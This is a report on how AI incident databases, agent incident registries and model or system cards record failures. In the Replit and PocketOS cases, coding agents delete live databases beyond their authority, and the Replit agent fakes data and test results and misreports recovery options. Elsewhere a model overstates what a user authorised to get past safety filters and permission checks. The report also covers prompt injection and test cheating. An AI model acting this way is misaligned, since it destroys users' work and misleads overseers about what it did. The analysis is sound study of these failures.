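MIT's taxonomy has the closest match, a subdomain called "overreliance and unsafe use" that explicitly includes emotional dependence. But the subdomain also includes trusting a chatbot's advice in a medical emergency. People with these two problems may need very different help, and readers can learn little about either problem from a combined count.

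Five of MIT's seven domains account for 948 of the 988 labelled incidents. If each incident has one domain, the other two, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm, share only 40. Emotional reliance falls under human-computer interaction, but we can't infer much from this small count about how common it is because, as Hoffmann notes, the effects of AI companions on relationships rarely appear as individual incidents. Some cases may also be under other headings. If a chatbot encouraged a dependent user to attempt suicide, an annotator could reasonably choose "exposure to toxic content", which includes encouraging harmful action.

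### Harm from several AI systems

Suppose two banks' trading programs each sell a share because the other is selling, and the price collapses within minutes. Hoffmann and Frase report that trading algorithms have played a part in several real market crashes. The result is easy to label as financial loss under CSET's categories or economic harm under the OECD's, but it is much harder to record that neither program would have caused the crash alone.

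CSET's labels record whether several AI systems were interacting, which is more than most schemes offer. But a "yes" would apply equally to two trading programs and to the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case. Annotators would also have to establish that the trading programs were AI, because CSET excludes systems that only follow fixed rules. A bank is unlikely to publish the information they would need.

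Dixon and Frase adopt the OECD's definition of an incident, which allows for "one or more AI systems". Under their proposal, a company would attach a card describing each system. Two accurate cards could still omit how the systems reacted to each other.

The MIT list used in the AIID has no category for interacting systems. An annotator would probably pick "lack of capability or robustness", which would be misleading if each program did what its designers intended. A useful record would need to include the order in which the systems acted and the information that passed between them.

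### Possible harm to an AI system

Nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, so listing AI suffering as an established harm on an incident form would overstate what is known. But if the form had no place for the possibility, researchers who later needed evidence about how people treated AI systems would have trouble finding it.

Under CSET's framework, a "thing" can be a victim. If an AI agent corrupted another company's model, annotators could treat this as property damage. The framework does not cover a person tormenting a chatbot, because the harm has to come from an AI system's behaviour. The OECD's definition covers harm to people, communities, property and the environment, so a harmed AI system would most naturally count as property, with its owner as the victim.

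MIT's taxonomy is the exception, with a subdomain for "AI welfare and rights". Its definition covers ethical considerations and discussions about the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. This definition works for sorting academic papers, but an annotator with a specific case would not know whether abusive messages, deletion or a change to the model's training should count.

The database contains very few incidents that could be examples of harm to AI welfare. Of the 261 incidents in MIT's domain for AI safety, failures and limitations, 253 are in one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness". The four other subdomains, which include AI welfare and AI that pursues its own goals, have eight incidents between them.

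A better form could describe how an AI system was treated and leave open whether the system had any experience of it. For example, the form could state that a user sent a chatbot 4,000 abusive messages over a month.

### Risk lists and past events

Researchers write a risk list to cover everything that might go wrong, whereas annotators need to choose a label that fits the evidence about one event. Sidhu and colleagues describe this mismatch as an open problem, and the MIT totals illustrate it.

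Two domains contain eight of the 23 subdomains but account for only 40 incidents, or 4% of the labelled cases. Some of these subdomains, such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", are conditions that may contribute to many incidents but rarely appear as incidents themselves. If a company rushed out a self-driving car to beat a rival, regulators failed to check it, and it hit a cyclist, the reports would describe the car's failure to detect the cyclist. A labeller would naturally choose "lack of capability or robustness", and the count would omit the competition and the weak regulation.

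That popular subdomain, by contrast, is too broad. It holds about a quarter of all the labelled incidents and could include a fatal crash, a wrong diagnosis and the football camera incident. Someone designing safety rules would have to sort its incidents again by hand.

Sources differ on whether pollution from data centres counts as an AI harm. AIAAIC has a record of smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The smog would fit MIT's "environmental harm" subdomain, which includes the effects of running AI hardware. Agarwal and Nene argue that it should not be recorded as an AI incident, since no AI application produced it. CSET requires a direct link to an AI system's behaviour, which also suggests excluding it. Any harm to people living near the turbines would therefore be counted in only some of the statistics.

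Researchers can still use empty categories on a risk list to identify problems that incident reports are unlikely to reveal, such as growing inequality, and then measure them in another way. Ranking the risks by the number of incidents in each category would be a mistake.

### One taxonomy or several

Agarwal and Nene want standard categories and database fields so that researchers can combine records from different countries and industries. Without these standards, a rise in one database and a fall in another may reflect only different definitions.

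Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between definitions and taxonomies. Conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because a company needs to know whether it must file a report. Taxonomies can differ more safely because they answer different questions. A lawyer studying compensation may need to know who lost money, while an engineer needs to know which component failed. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three in use. Each must be good and complete enough for inclusion, but its contributors remain responsible for it.

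The argument is strong in principle but weaker when most incidents have no labels. Connecting types of harm with causes of failure requires both sets of labels on the same incidents. Of the 750 incidents, 214 have harm labels and 188 have cause labels, so only about 54 would have both by chance. The real number may be higher if annotators favoured the same well-known cases, but those cases would be an even less typical sample.

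As a compromise, Hoffmann and Frase propose that organisations share a small core, including the harmed party, the AI system and whether harm had occurred, and add their own categories to it. Each organisation would publish its definitions so that others could translate between them. This takes less effort than forcing everyone to use one long list, and it leaves room for harms that nobody has foreseen.

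Researchers can translate between categories only if records keep the original facts. A later researcher cannot reconcile CSET's two definitions of a near miss from a ticked box, but could apply either one given a note that the junction was empty.

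## Recording why a system failed, and what an agent did

If a self-driving car ran a red light, a note that the junction was empty would help a researcher decide whether it was a near miss, but would not explain why the car failed to stop. The repair would depend on whether the camera missed the light, the software misclassified it as a street lamp, or a recent update introduced a bug.

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, distinguish the observable characteristics of an incident from its underlying factors. They compared the fields of three AI incident databases and found that these mostly covered details such as sector and location and omitted critical information about causes. They warn that a taxonomy that relies too much on observable characteristics can make different failures look alike.

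### Two Teslas with the same labels

On Thanksgiving Day 2022, a Tesla changed lanes on San Francisco's Bay Bridge and braked abruptly. Eight cars crashed and nine people had minor injuries. The driver told police that the car's "Full Self-Driving" software had braked unexpectedly. In July 2021, another Tesla owner posted a video in which Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and kept slowing the car.

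The AI Incident Database's *Incident 434* covers the pileup, and *Incident 145* covers the moon. They have the same four MIT labels: caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment, and "lack of capability or robustness".

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use a pair of Tesla accidents like these to show what such labels leave out. A taxonomy could give both accidents the same type of harm and the same technical cause, such as "distribution shift", meaning that a model was used in conditions unlike those in its training data. The database's record of the moon case doesn't mention a crash, but if another driver had run into the slowing car, both records would describe a collision behind a Tesla that had slowed for no good reason. Training Tesla's software on more pictures of a low moon might do nothing to prevent another pileup on the bridge.

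The highway patrol could not at first confirm that Full Self-Driving was on during the pileup and said that Tesla would know, according to Entrepreneur's *Tesla Driver Says Full Self-Driving Mode Caused 8-Car Crash*. Federal data later showed that the car's driver-assist software had been on within 30 seconds of the crash, CNN reported in *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* (2023). This makes the driver's account more plausible but does not prove that the software applied the brakes.

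### Goals, methods and failures

The AIID hosts one taxonomy designed specifically for technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe how experts can infer likely causes from public reports that rarely state them. Their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) has three linked lists:

- **Goals:** what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition
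- **Methods:** how its developers built it, for example with a particular type of neural network
- **Failures:** the technical reasons for the harm, such as training data that represents some groups poorly

Annotators begin with the system's goal, because news reports nearly always reveal it. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which methods those systems used. They combine this with expert knowledge to choose a likely method, then repeat the process to choose likely failures.

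Suppose a news story about a wrongful arrest reveals only that the police used face recognition. An annotator could find that similar systems in the database mostly used convolutional neural networks, a common design for analysing images, and often made more mistakes with some ethnic groups. The annotator could then give the new case the same labels, but would have to mark them as guesses.

GMF annotators mark each label as "known" if it is almost certainly right, or "potential" if it is probably right. They also attach the passage that supports each label and can explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential", and each incident had an average of 3.8 failure causes. Some of these causes may have acted together, while others may be competing explanations, so a count of failure labels is partly a count of hypotheses.

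The markers are still much better than labels that all look equally certain. The MIT label for the pileup lists AI as the main cause, although the public evidence leaves room for doubt. A "potential" marker would have shown that doubt.

One weakness of the method is that guesses about old incidents influence guesses about new ones. If annotators misjudged several early face recognition cases, the mistake could spread to later ones, although a reviewer could trace it using the written explanations.

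The method also depends on having similar incidents to consult. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known goals are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. One incident lists code generation as a potential goal, so someone trying to explain a coding agent's failure would probably find few useful precedents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a fixed list of technologies from a few years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Annotators can avoid this problem by adding new categories, but frequent additions make it harder to compare years.

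GMF has no suitable failure label when an AI system works as intended and still causes harm, as when a scammer uses software to clone a voice perfectly. Paeth and colleagues give the example of deepfakes in Turkey's 2023 presidential election, and note that harms to society as a whole may not involve a technical fault either. They suggest leaving such incidents out of GMF.

That suits an engineer looking for bugs, but it excludes many of the database's cases. "Malicious actors and misuse" is the largest MIT domain in the AI Incident Database, with 283 incidents. Some of these involve a fault, such as a chatbot filter that failed to stop a scammer, but others don't, so a chart of GMF causes would overstate the share of AI harm that technical faults cause.

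### Three kinds of cause in agent incidents

The causes of an agent's failure are harder to find because agents use tools, take many steps, and act on information from many places. Ezell and colleagues based their framework for agent incidents on methods from aviation and other industries, where investigators trace an accident back from someone's mistake to the conditions that made it likely. The framework divides causes into three kinds.

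| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (scaffolding) | After a change to its system prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A customer service agent gives generic advice because a limit on data requests blocks it from a customer's order history |
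| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to write it again |

System factors can cause a whole series of incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The company later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. If OpenAI could not immediately identify the cause with full access to the model, an outsider working from news reports would have had little chance of finding it.

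Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues group them by the four steps at which they can occur, using the example of a coding agent adding payments to a website. The agent could overlook existing code (observation), bill customers only once because it misunderstands what a subscription is (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or forget to handle errors (action). The researchers use "cognitive" to describe patterns in an agent's behaviour, and do not assume that agents think like people.

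An incident usually has more than one kind of cause. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The developer could address a system factor by filtering the agent's inputs, and the company using the agent could address a contextual factor by blocking untrusted websites. The line between system and contextual factors is sometimes blurred, but the researchers mainly want investigators to find every useful repair.

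The framework has no separate category for management decisions, such as letting an agent use a live database without supervision. One of the aviation schemes it draws on has four levels, two of which cover the organisation and its supervisors. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies keep records of approvals, oversight and the risks they knowingly accepted, which would fill part of this gap.

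### The evidence investigators need

An investigator needs evidence to choose between these causes, and the companies that develop or use the agent hold most of it. Because much of this evidence is sensitive, Ezell and colleagues separate what should go in a report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
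| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Prompts, documents the agent read, its reasoning traces and its actions, with times |
| System information | The exact model and system version, and links to public documentation | Training details, a history of changes, and secure access to the system so that investigators can recreate the incident |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version and capabilities | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back and how the agent got access |

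A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working through a task. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's trace included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But a trace does not always match the process that produced the answer, and OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore also need a record of what the agent did.

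That record may not exist when someone asks for it. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, though this also means storing more private information.

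Public databases almost never include activity logs, details of the system's configuration or information about the agent's tools. For example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let a malicious email extract private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had not caught the hidden instructions or blocked the harmful output. Without such records, they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

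Sometimes the only explanation for a failure comes from the person who was using the agent. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* describes a case from February 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent deleted large numbers of emails belonging to a director of alignment at Meta. The agent had been instructed not to act, and it ignored commands to stop. The most common explanation is that the software lost the instruction when it shortened a long conversation to save space. As of June 2026, that explanation rested on the operator's reconstruction, which nobody else had examined.

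According to TinyFish, the proposed AI incident reporting system SAFE would require companies to preserve nine kinds of evidence after a reportable event, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, is an attempt to use only public sources to record how agents fail. The researchers searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering events that became public between 2022 and 2026.

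Each record needs a source the researchers could retrieve and a quotation that supports the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this evidence. Several articles about one event count as one record, and so does a malware campaign, however many people it affected.

The registry's main fields are much closer to the mechanics of an agent failure than those of the general databases.

| Field | What it records |
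|---|---|
| Agent's role | Whether the agent acted, an AI system was the target, a person acted on AI output, or someone only elicited a response |
| Autonomy | Assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous |
| Tools and setting | The agent's capabilities and the type of system involved, such as a coding agent or browser agent |
| Trigger | One of eight groups, including prompt injection, malicious components, the physical environment and autonomous action with no adversary |
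| Safeguards | Any controls the source describes and whether the agent or an attacker got around them |
| Route to disclosure | An attack or attempt in the wild, a safety failure, a responsible disclosure or a research demonstration |
| Outcome | Whether a real party suffered a consequence |

The role field prevents a common confusion about who or what took the harmful action. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, an AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on what the AI produced in 36. The other two involved only an elicited response. A general database could describe all of these as AI incidents without making these distinctions.

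Annotators judge autonomy by what happened in the event, not by how the product was advertised. Copilot counts as an assistant in the email case because it retrieved the malicious email while answering a user's request. A bot that monitored posts and published replies without human review counts as fully autonomous.

### Failures with no adversary

The registry has 92 safety failures, which are incidents that no adversary triggered, and 87 of them caused realised harm. Not all of them involve chatbots with tools. The researchers' figures imply the following breakdown.

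| Type of safety failure | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| A physical system without generative AI, such as a self-driving vehicle, acted | 44 | 43 |
| A generative AI agent acted | 38 | 34 |
| The agent did not take the harmful action itself | 10 | 10 |

The share with realised harm is high, about 95%, partly because of how the public learns about such failures. A researcher who finds a security flaw has good reason to publish it before anyone is hurt, but a company whose agent almost deletes its files has no such reason and may never disclose it. The 95% therefore does not mean that an agent's mistakes nearly always cause harm.

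Kumar and colleagues also matched their records to a list of ten security risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. At least one category applied to 451 records. The other 36 were outside the list's scope, mostly because they involved non-generative systems that failed to perceive their surroundings or plan a safe action. The researchers marked these as out of scope instead of leaving the field blank, so readers can tell that the records were checked against the list.

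### Limits of the registry

One curator made or settled the initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see those labels. Accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently, so this check could catch obvious mistakes but could not show how often two people would agree. The researchers therefore report no agreement rate.

They do estimate how much one difficult judgement, the agent's role, could affect the results. They flagged that role as debatable in 113 records. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm. Reassigning all the debatable cases in whichever way most changed that figure could lower it to 27% or raise it to 42%.

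Missing evidence is a bigger problem. According to its page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* records what an agent "could touch" and whether a safeguard held, but public sources often lack this information. In the paper, the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 of them (80%) the sources do not show how safeguards performed.

The registry also has no exposure data, so it cannot be used to calculate failure rates. Among records in which generative agents acted, 8% of those about assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. These percentages describe only the recorded cases, and do not establish that greater autonomy makes agents almost seven times as dangerous.

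Most of that gap comes from the mix of sources. Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, made up 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in six of the seven about assistants and 30 of the 33 about fully autonomous agents, so the gap almost disappears. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect of autonomy, but they do not support the alarming comparison.

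Kumar and colleagues searched in English. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. The company's customers may care more about attacks than about ordinary mistakes. Even so, the researchers emphasise failures that involve no attacker, which many security tests ignore.

### The Replit deletion in four records

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes, despite repeated instructions to leave everything alone. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent had also produced fake data and test results.

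When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's instructions described a rollback feature that included database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

The table compares how four schemes would record the case. The registry's entries follow from Kumar and colleagues' coding rules and their discussion of the incident.

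| Scheme | Main entries | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Replit among the developers and deployers; SaaStr and Lemkin among those harmed; a description of the freeze, fake data and false claim about the rollback | It has no fields for the agent's permissions, the commands it ran or whether anyone recovered the data |
| OECD AIM | An incident with economic or property harm and reputational harm; a business affected | Its task labels omit the agent's ability to run commands, and its explanation calls the data loss permanent |
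| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment | It has no place for the freeze, the agent's access or the false claim |
| Agent Incident Registry | The agent acted, semi-autonomously and with no adversary, and caused realised harm | It cannot establish what the agent had access to and has too little evidence to analyse reversibility |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives the best short account, but most of the important details are in the description, so someone who wanted every case in which an agent ignored an instruction to stop would have to search the text and hope that editors had used similar words. An editor linked the case to one in which Google's Gemini coding tool reportedly deleted a user's files. The database's automatic list of similar incidents, which is based on wording, instead shows a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas,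 a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake.

The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists the system's tasks as "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots". Those labels would also fit a chatbot that only writes text. A language model wrote the record's explanation, including the claim that the data was permanently lost. A field for reversibility could still have been filled in wrongly, but it would have given a later editor an obvious place to correct that claim.

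Under the MIT taxonomy, the deletion has the same causal labels and subdomain as both Tesla cases. The label "unintentional" is reasonable, because nobody seems to have wanted to lose the data, but it covers both an agent that never registered the freeze and one that registered it and carried on. Replit might need to repeat the instruction or make it more prominent for the first agent, while for the second it would be safer to block access until the freeze ended.

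The registry can record more about how the failure happened, including that it was not a cyberattack and that the agent ran several important commands without asking for approval each time. Choosing an OWASP category is harder. "Tool misuse" applies if an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its granted privileges, while "rogue agents" covers harmful behaviour outside its authorised scope. Replit's agent evidently had the technical ability to delete the database, but Lemkin had told it not to make changes. The choice depends on whether written instructions limit an agent's authority or only technical restrictions do. The registry allows more than one category, so an annotator could apply both.

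All four schemes also rely on uncertain evidence about what the agent did and why. According to Tom's Hardware, the precise numbers of lost records and the claim that the agent had "panicked" both came from the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions. The agent had invented data and was wrong about the rollback, so its explanation deserves little trust. An investigator using Ezell and colleagues' framework would want the log of commands, the exact wording of the freeze and a list of the agent's permissions.

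In a similar case in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes rental management software, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to a misinterpreted task. ITPro reported a fuller account from the company's founder, who said the agent was working in a test environment, found a mismatched login credential and tried to fix the mismatch by using an access token to delete live infrastructure.

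The PocketOS and Replit cases would probably get the same MIT labels. A freeze enforced by the software might have protected Lemkin's database, but PocketOS would have benefited more from a token that worked only in the test environment and backups the agent could not delete.

### Why security catalogues fit poorly

Enkrypt AI describes its registry as "CVE for agent incidents". CVE is the numbered list of software flaws that helped inspire the AIID. It works well for the Copilot email flaw (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers found a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and Microsoft fixed it.

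The Replit deletion is harder to fit into that pattern. No attacker was involved, and the agent used access it already had. Letting an agent delete a live database during a freeze is arguably a security flaw in the platform. A CVE entry could warn other customers, but it would describe the product's weakness and leave out most of the event, including Lemkin's repeated instructions and the false claim about recovery. If the agent simply followed instructions unreliably, there might also be no single line of code to fix.

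MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It can help a company understand how someone poisoned a model's training data or slipped instructions into a document. But if an agent deletes a database while trying to finish an ordinary task, there is no attacker's technique to look up. The Hugging Face break-in fits the catalogue only partly, because the agents used familiar hacking techniques but no outside attacker directed them.

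Kumar and colleagues therefore made links to CVE and ATLAS optional, and warned readers not to treat a missing link as evidence that nothing went wrong. OWASP's list is more flexible because some of its categories can apply without an attacker, such as "tool misuse" and "cascading failures", in which a fault spreads from one agent or process to others. Others still require one, such as "agent goal hijack", in which someone supplies malicious content.

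The same emphasis on attackers affects how developers test agents. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests made by combining 17 tools with 62 attacks. Every test hides an attacker's instruction in the information a tool returns, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

The researchers recommend looking for that kind of failure by varying the agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions without adding malicious content. A tester could give a coding agent access to a copy of a live database, announce a freeze halfway through a long task and then introduce an error that the agent could most easily clear by deleting everything.

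## What model cards and system cards leave out

Testers can start with the card a developer published alongside its model to see what the developer has already checked. The card mostly describes tests the developer ran before the model's public release, whereas an incident record describes a failure after it happened.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), when most models performed a single task. Their format has nine sections.

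| Section | What the developer writes there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses the model is not suitable for |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that could affect the results |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing |
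| Training data | The data used to build the model |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results, broken down by the factors above |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, including tests that nobody has done |

One example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, with separate error rates for older and younger men and women. The format suits that kind of model, which does much the same thing in every product. None of the model card's nine sections is for incidents.

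System cards for today's chatbots and agents are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. The card covers seven areas:

- catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons
- hacking
- responses to harmful requests
- misuse of agents and attacks on them
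- alignment, or whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends
- the model's possible welfare
- capabilities, such as programming and office work

Anthropic seems to have kept this layout for its next card, in November. The section numbers in Mowshowitz's (2026) review of that card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, match those in the September card.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also has an alignment section that explains how the company's tests relate to the model's training. It acknowledges that "evaluation awareness", where a model recognises that it is being tested, limits what the results can show.

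Both companies include unflattering results. OpenAI discloses that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

Despite their length, these cards keep the basic 2019 design, in which a developer describes one of its own models around the time of release. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, lists the "trained model" as the main object a model card documents. Anthropic calls the tests in its September card "pre-deployment evaluations" and ran most of them itself.

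### Failures that depend on time and place

Testing before release works best for failures that somebody has anticipated. Sidhu and colleagues note that real use can produce other failures, through new kinds of attack, unexpected uses or behaviour that did not appear in testing. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anyone relying on a card from before those disclosures would have seen the "very low" rating.

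A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's responses to harmful requests. Another company could build a product on the same model without those instructions and get worse results. Permissions vary even more between products. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database was able to because it had access to live data. No card for the underlying model could list everything that every customer will give it access to.

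Developers use their models internally before release, and the cards report some of that experience. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The new model triggered about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

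Companies normally publish a card only when they release a model. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so Hugging Face could not have learned about it from a release card before the attack.

A card is also a poor source of information about interactions between systems. Anthropic's September card includes tests of several agents working together, but it lists them under capabilities. An accurate description of one agent working alone might not reveal the coordination in the Hugging Face attack. Developers also cannot test their models alongside agents that other companies have not built yet.

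### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

The most consequential internal use of AI may be AI research, because it affects how quickly more powerful models arrive. In the September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was in line with current trends. It said outside testing by METR was consistent with its assessment that the risk from automated research was low.

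METR then got access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

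The September card builds on that risk report, so any mistake in the report could carry over to the card. The card's judgement about Mythos 5.1 may still be right, because a single model can follow the trend while the trend itself gets steeper. But an outsider who can only test the finished model is unlikely to notice that the company is producing new models faster. According to Mowshowitz's list, the November card has a section on METR's findings about Mythos 5.2, so a card can at least include an outsider's evidence.

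### Rare failures and average scores

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, those five averaged 86%.

On average, these models were unreliable on about one question in seven, but a card that gave only the single-try score would show a failure rate of about 3%. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A blind person who relies on a model to describe their surroundings would need to know that, but couldn't learn it from an overall score.

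A card that mentions rare failures may still leave readers unsure how much they matter. The workarounds that Anthropic found in internal use occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs). At a rate of 0.01%, a service that produced ten million completions a day would have 1,000 cases a day, but a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any. Monitoring real use is therefore a better way to find such failures than adding a few more tests before release.

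### Empty and copied risk sections

The examples so far come from companies that publish long cards, but most developers write much less. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined every model card on Hugging Face as of July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, and used a language model to extract the risks. On a sample of 50 cards, the model's answers agreed with those of human annotators 90% of the time.

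| | Number |
|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 |
| Cards that gave substantive information about risks | 9,668 |
| Cards left after the removal of duplicates | 2,672 |

Nearly 53,000 cards had a risk section that contained only the default template, which the developer had not filled in. About 2% of all cards contained real information about risks, and about 0.6% contained risk information that the developer had not also used on another card.

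Many developers adapt somebody else's model, and the new version probably inherits most of the original's flaws, so copying the section that describes them can be reasonable. But the copied section won't cover flaws that the adaptation adds. For example, a medical chatbot might give confident answers about drugs the original model would have refused to discuss.

The share of cards with any risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, and the sections got shorter. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a similar gap in AI bills of materials, which are standard lists of a model's components and properties. For models on Hugging Face, the fields that identify the model were nearly always complete, but information about limitations, safety and responsible use was sparse or missing.

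Some of the information missing from model cards exists in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) looked for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as pollution, in the documents for 26 models that write code. The model cards alone contained no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and aspect. Including the technical papers and other documents they referred to reduced this to 34%. Hugging Face has a field for carbon emissions, which all 26 cards omitted, although some of the technical papers contained evidence about emissions. A missing entry on a card therefore does not show that the developer never measured it.

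### Developers' warnings and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues also checked whether developers warn about the kinds of harm that later happen. They compared 37,401 mentions of risks in model cards with 967 risks that researchers had identified and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. All three were sorted into the MIT domains.

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical limitations and failures (37%). These two categories also accounted for about half of the recorded incidents (27% and 24%). The shares of mentions and incidents differ more in the other five categories.

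| Type of risk | Model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap is largest for malicious use. The developer of one text-to-video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces". The warning is accurate, but readers would have to work out for themselves that criminals could use the faces in a scam.

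Nobody can measure this gap as precisely as the percentages suggest. The figure for model cards includes copies, so one popular model's risk section could count hundreds of times. Most models on Hugging Face process language, while the AI Incident Database also covers cars, robots and deepfake videos. The developer of a translation model has no reason to warn about any of those. A fairer test would match each incident to the card for the model involved, but news reports often do not name the model.

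The comparison also doesn't show that researchers worry too much about unemployment or pollution, because slow harms like these rarely become incidents.

### How much the largest developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores.

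The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall probably exaggerates how much companies have cut back on disclosure, because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. Some companies did stop publishing information, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

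Companies were much readier to publish good news about what their models can do:

| What companies published | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Tests of its risks, released with the model | 4 |
| Evidence of how well their safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

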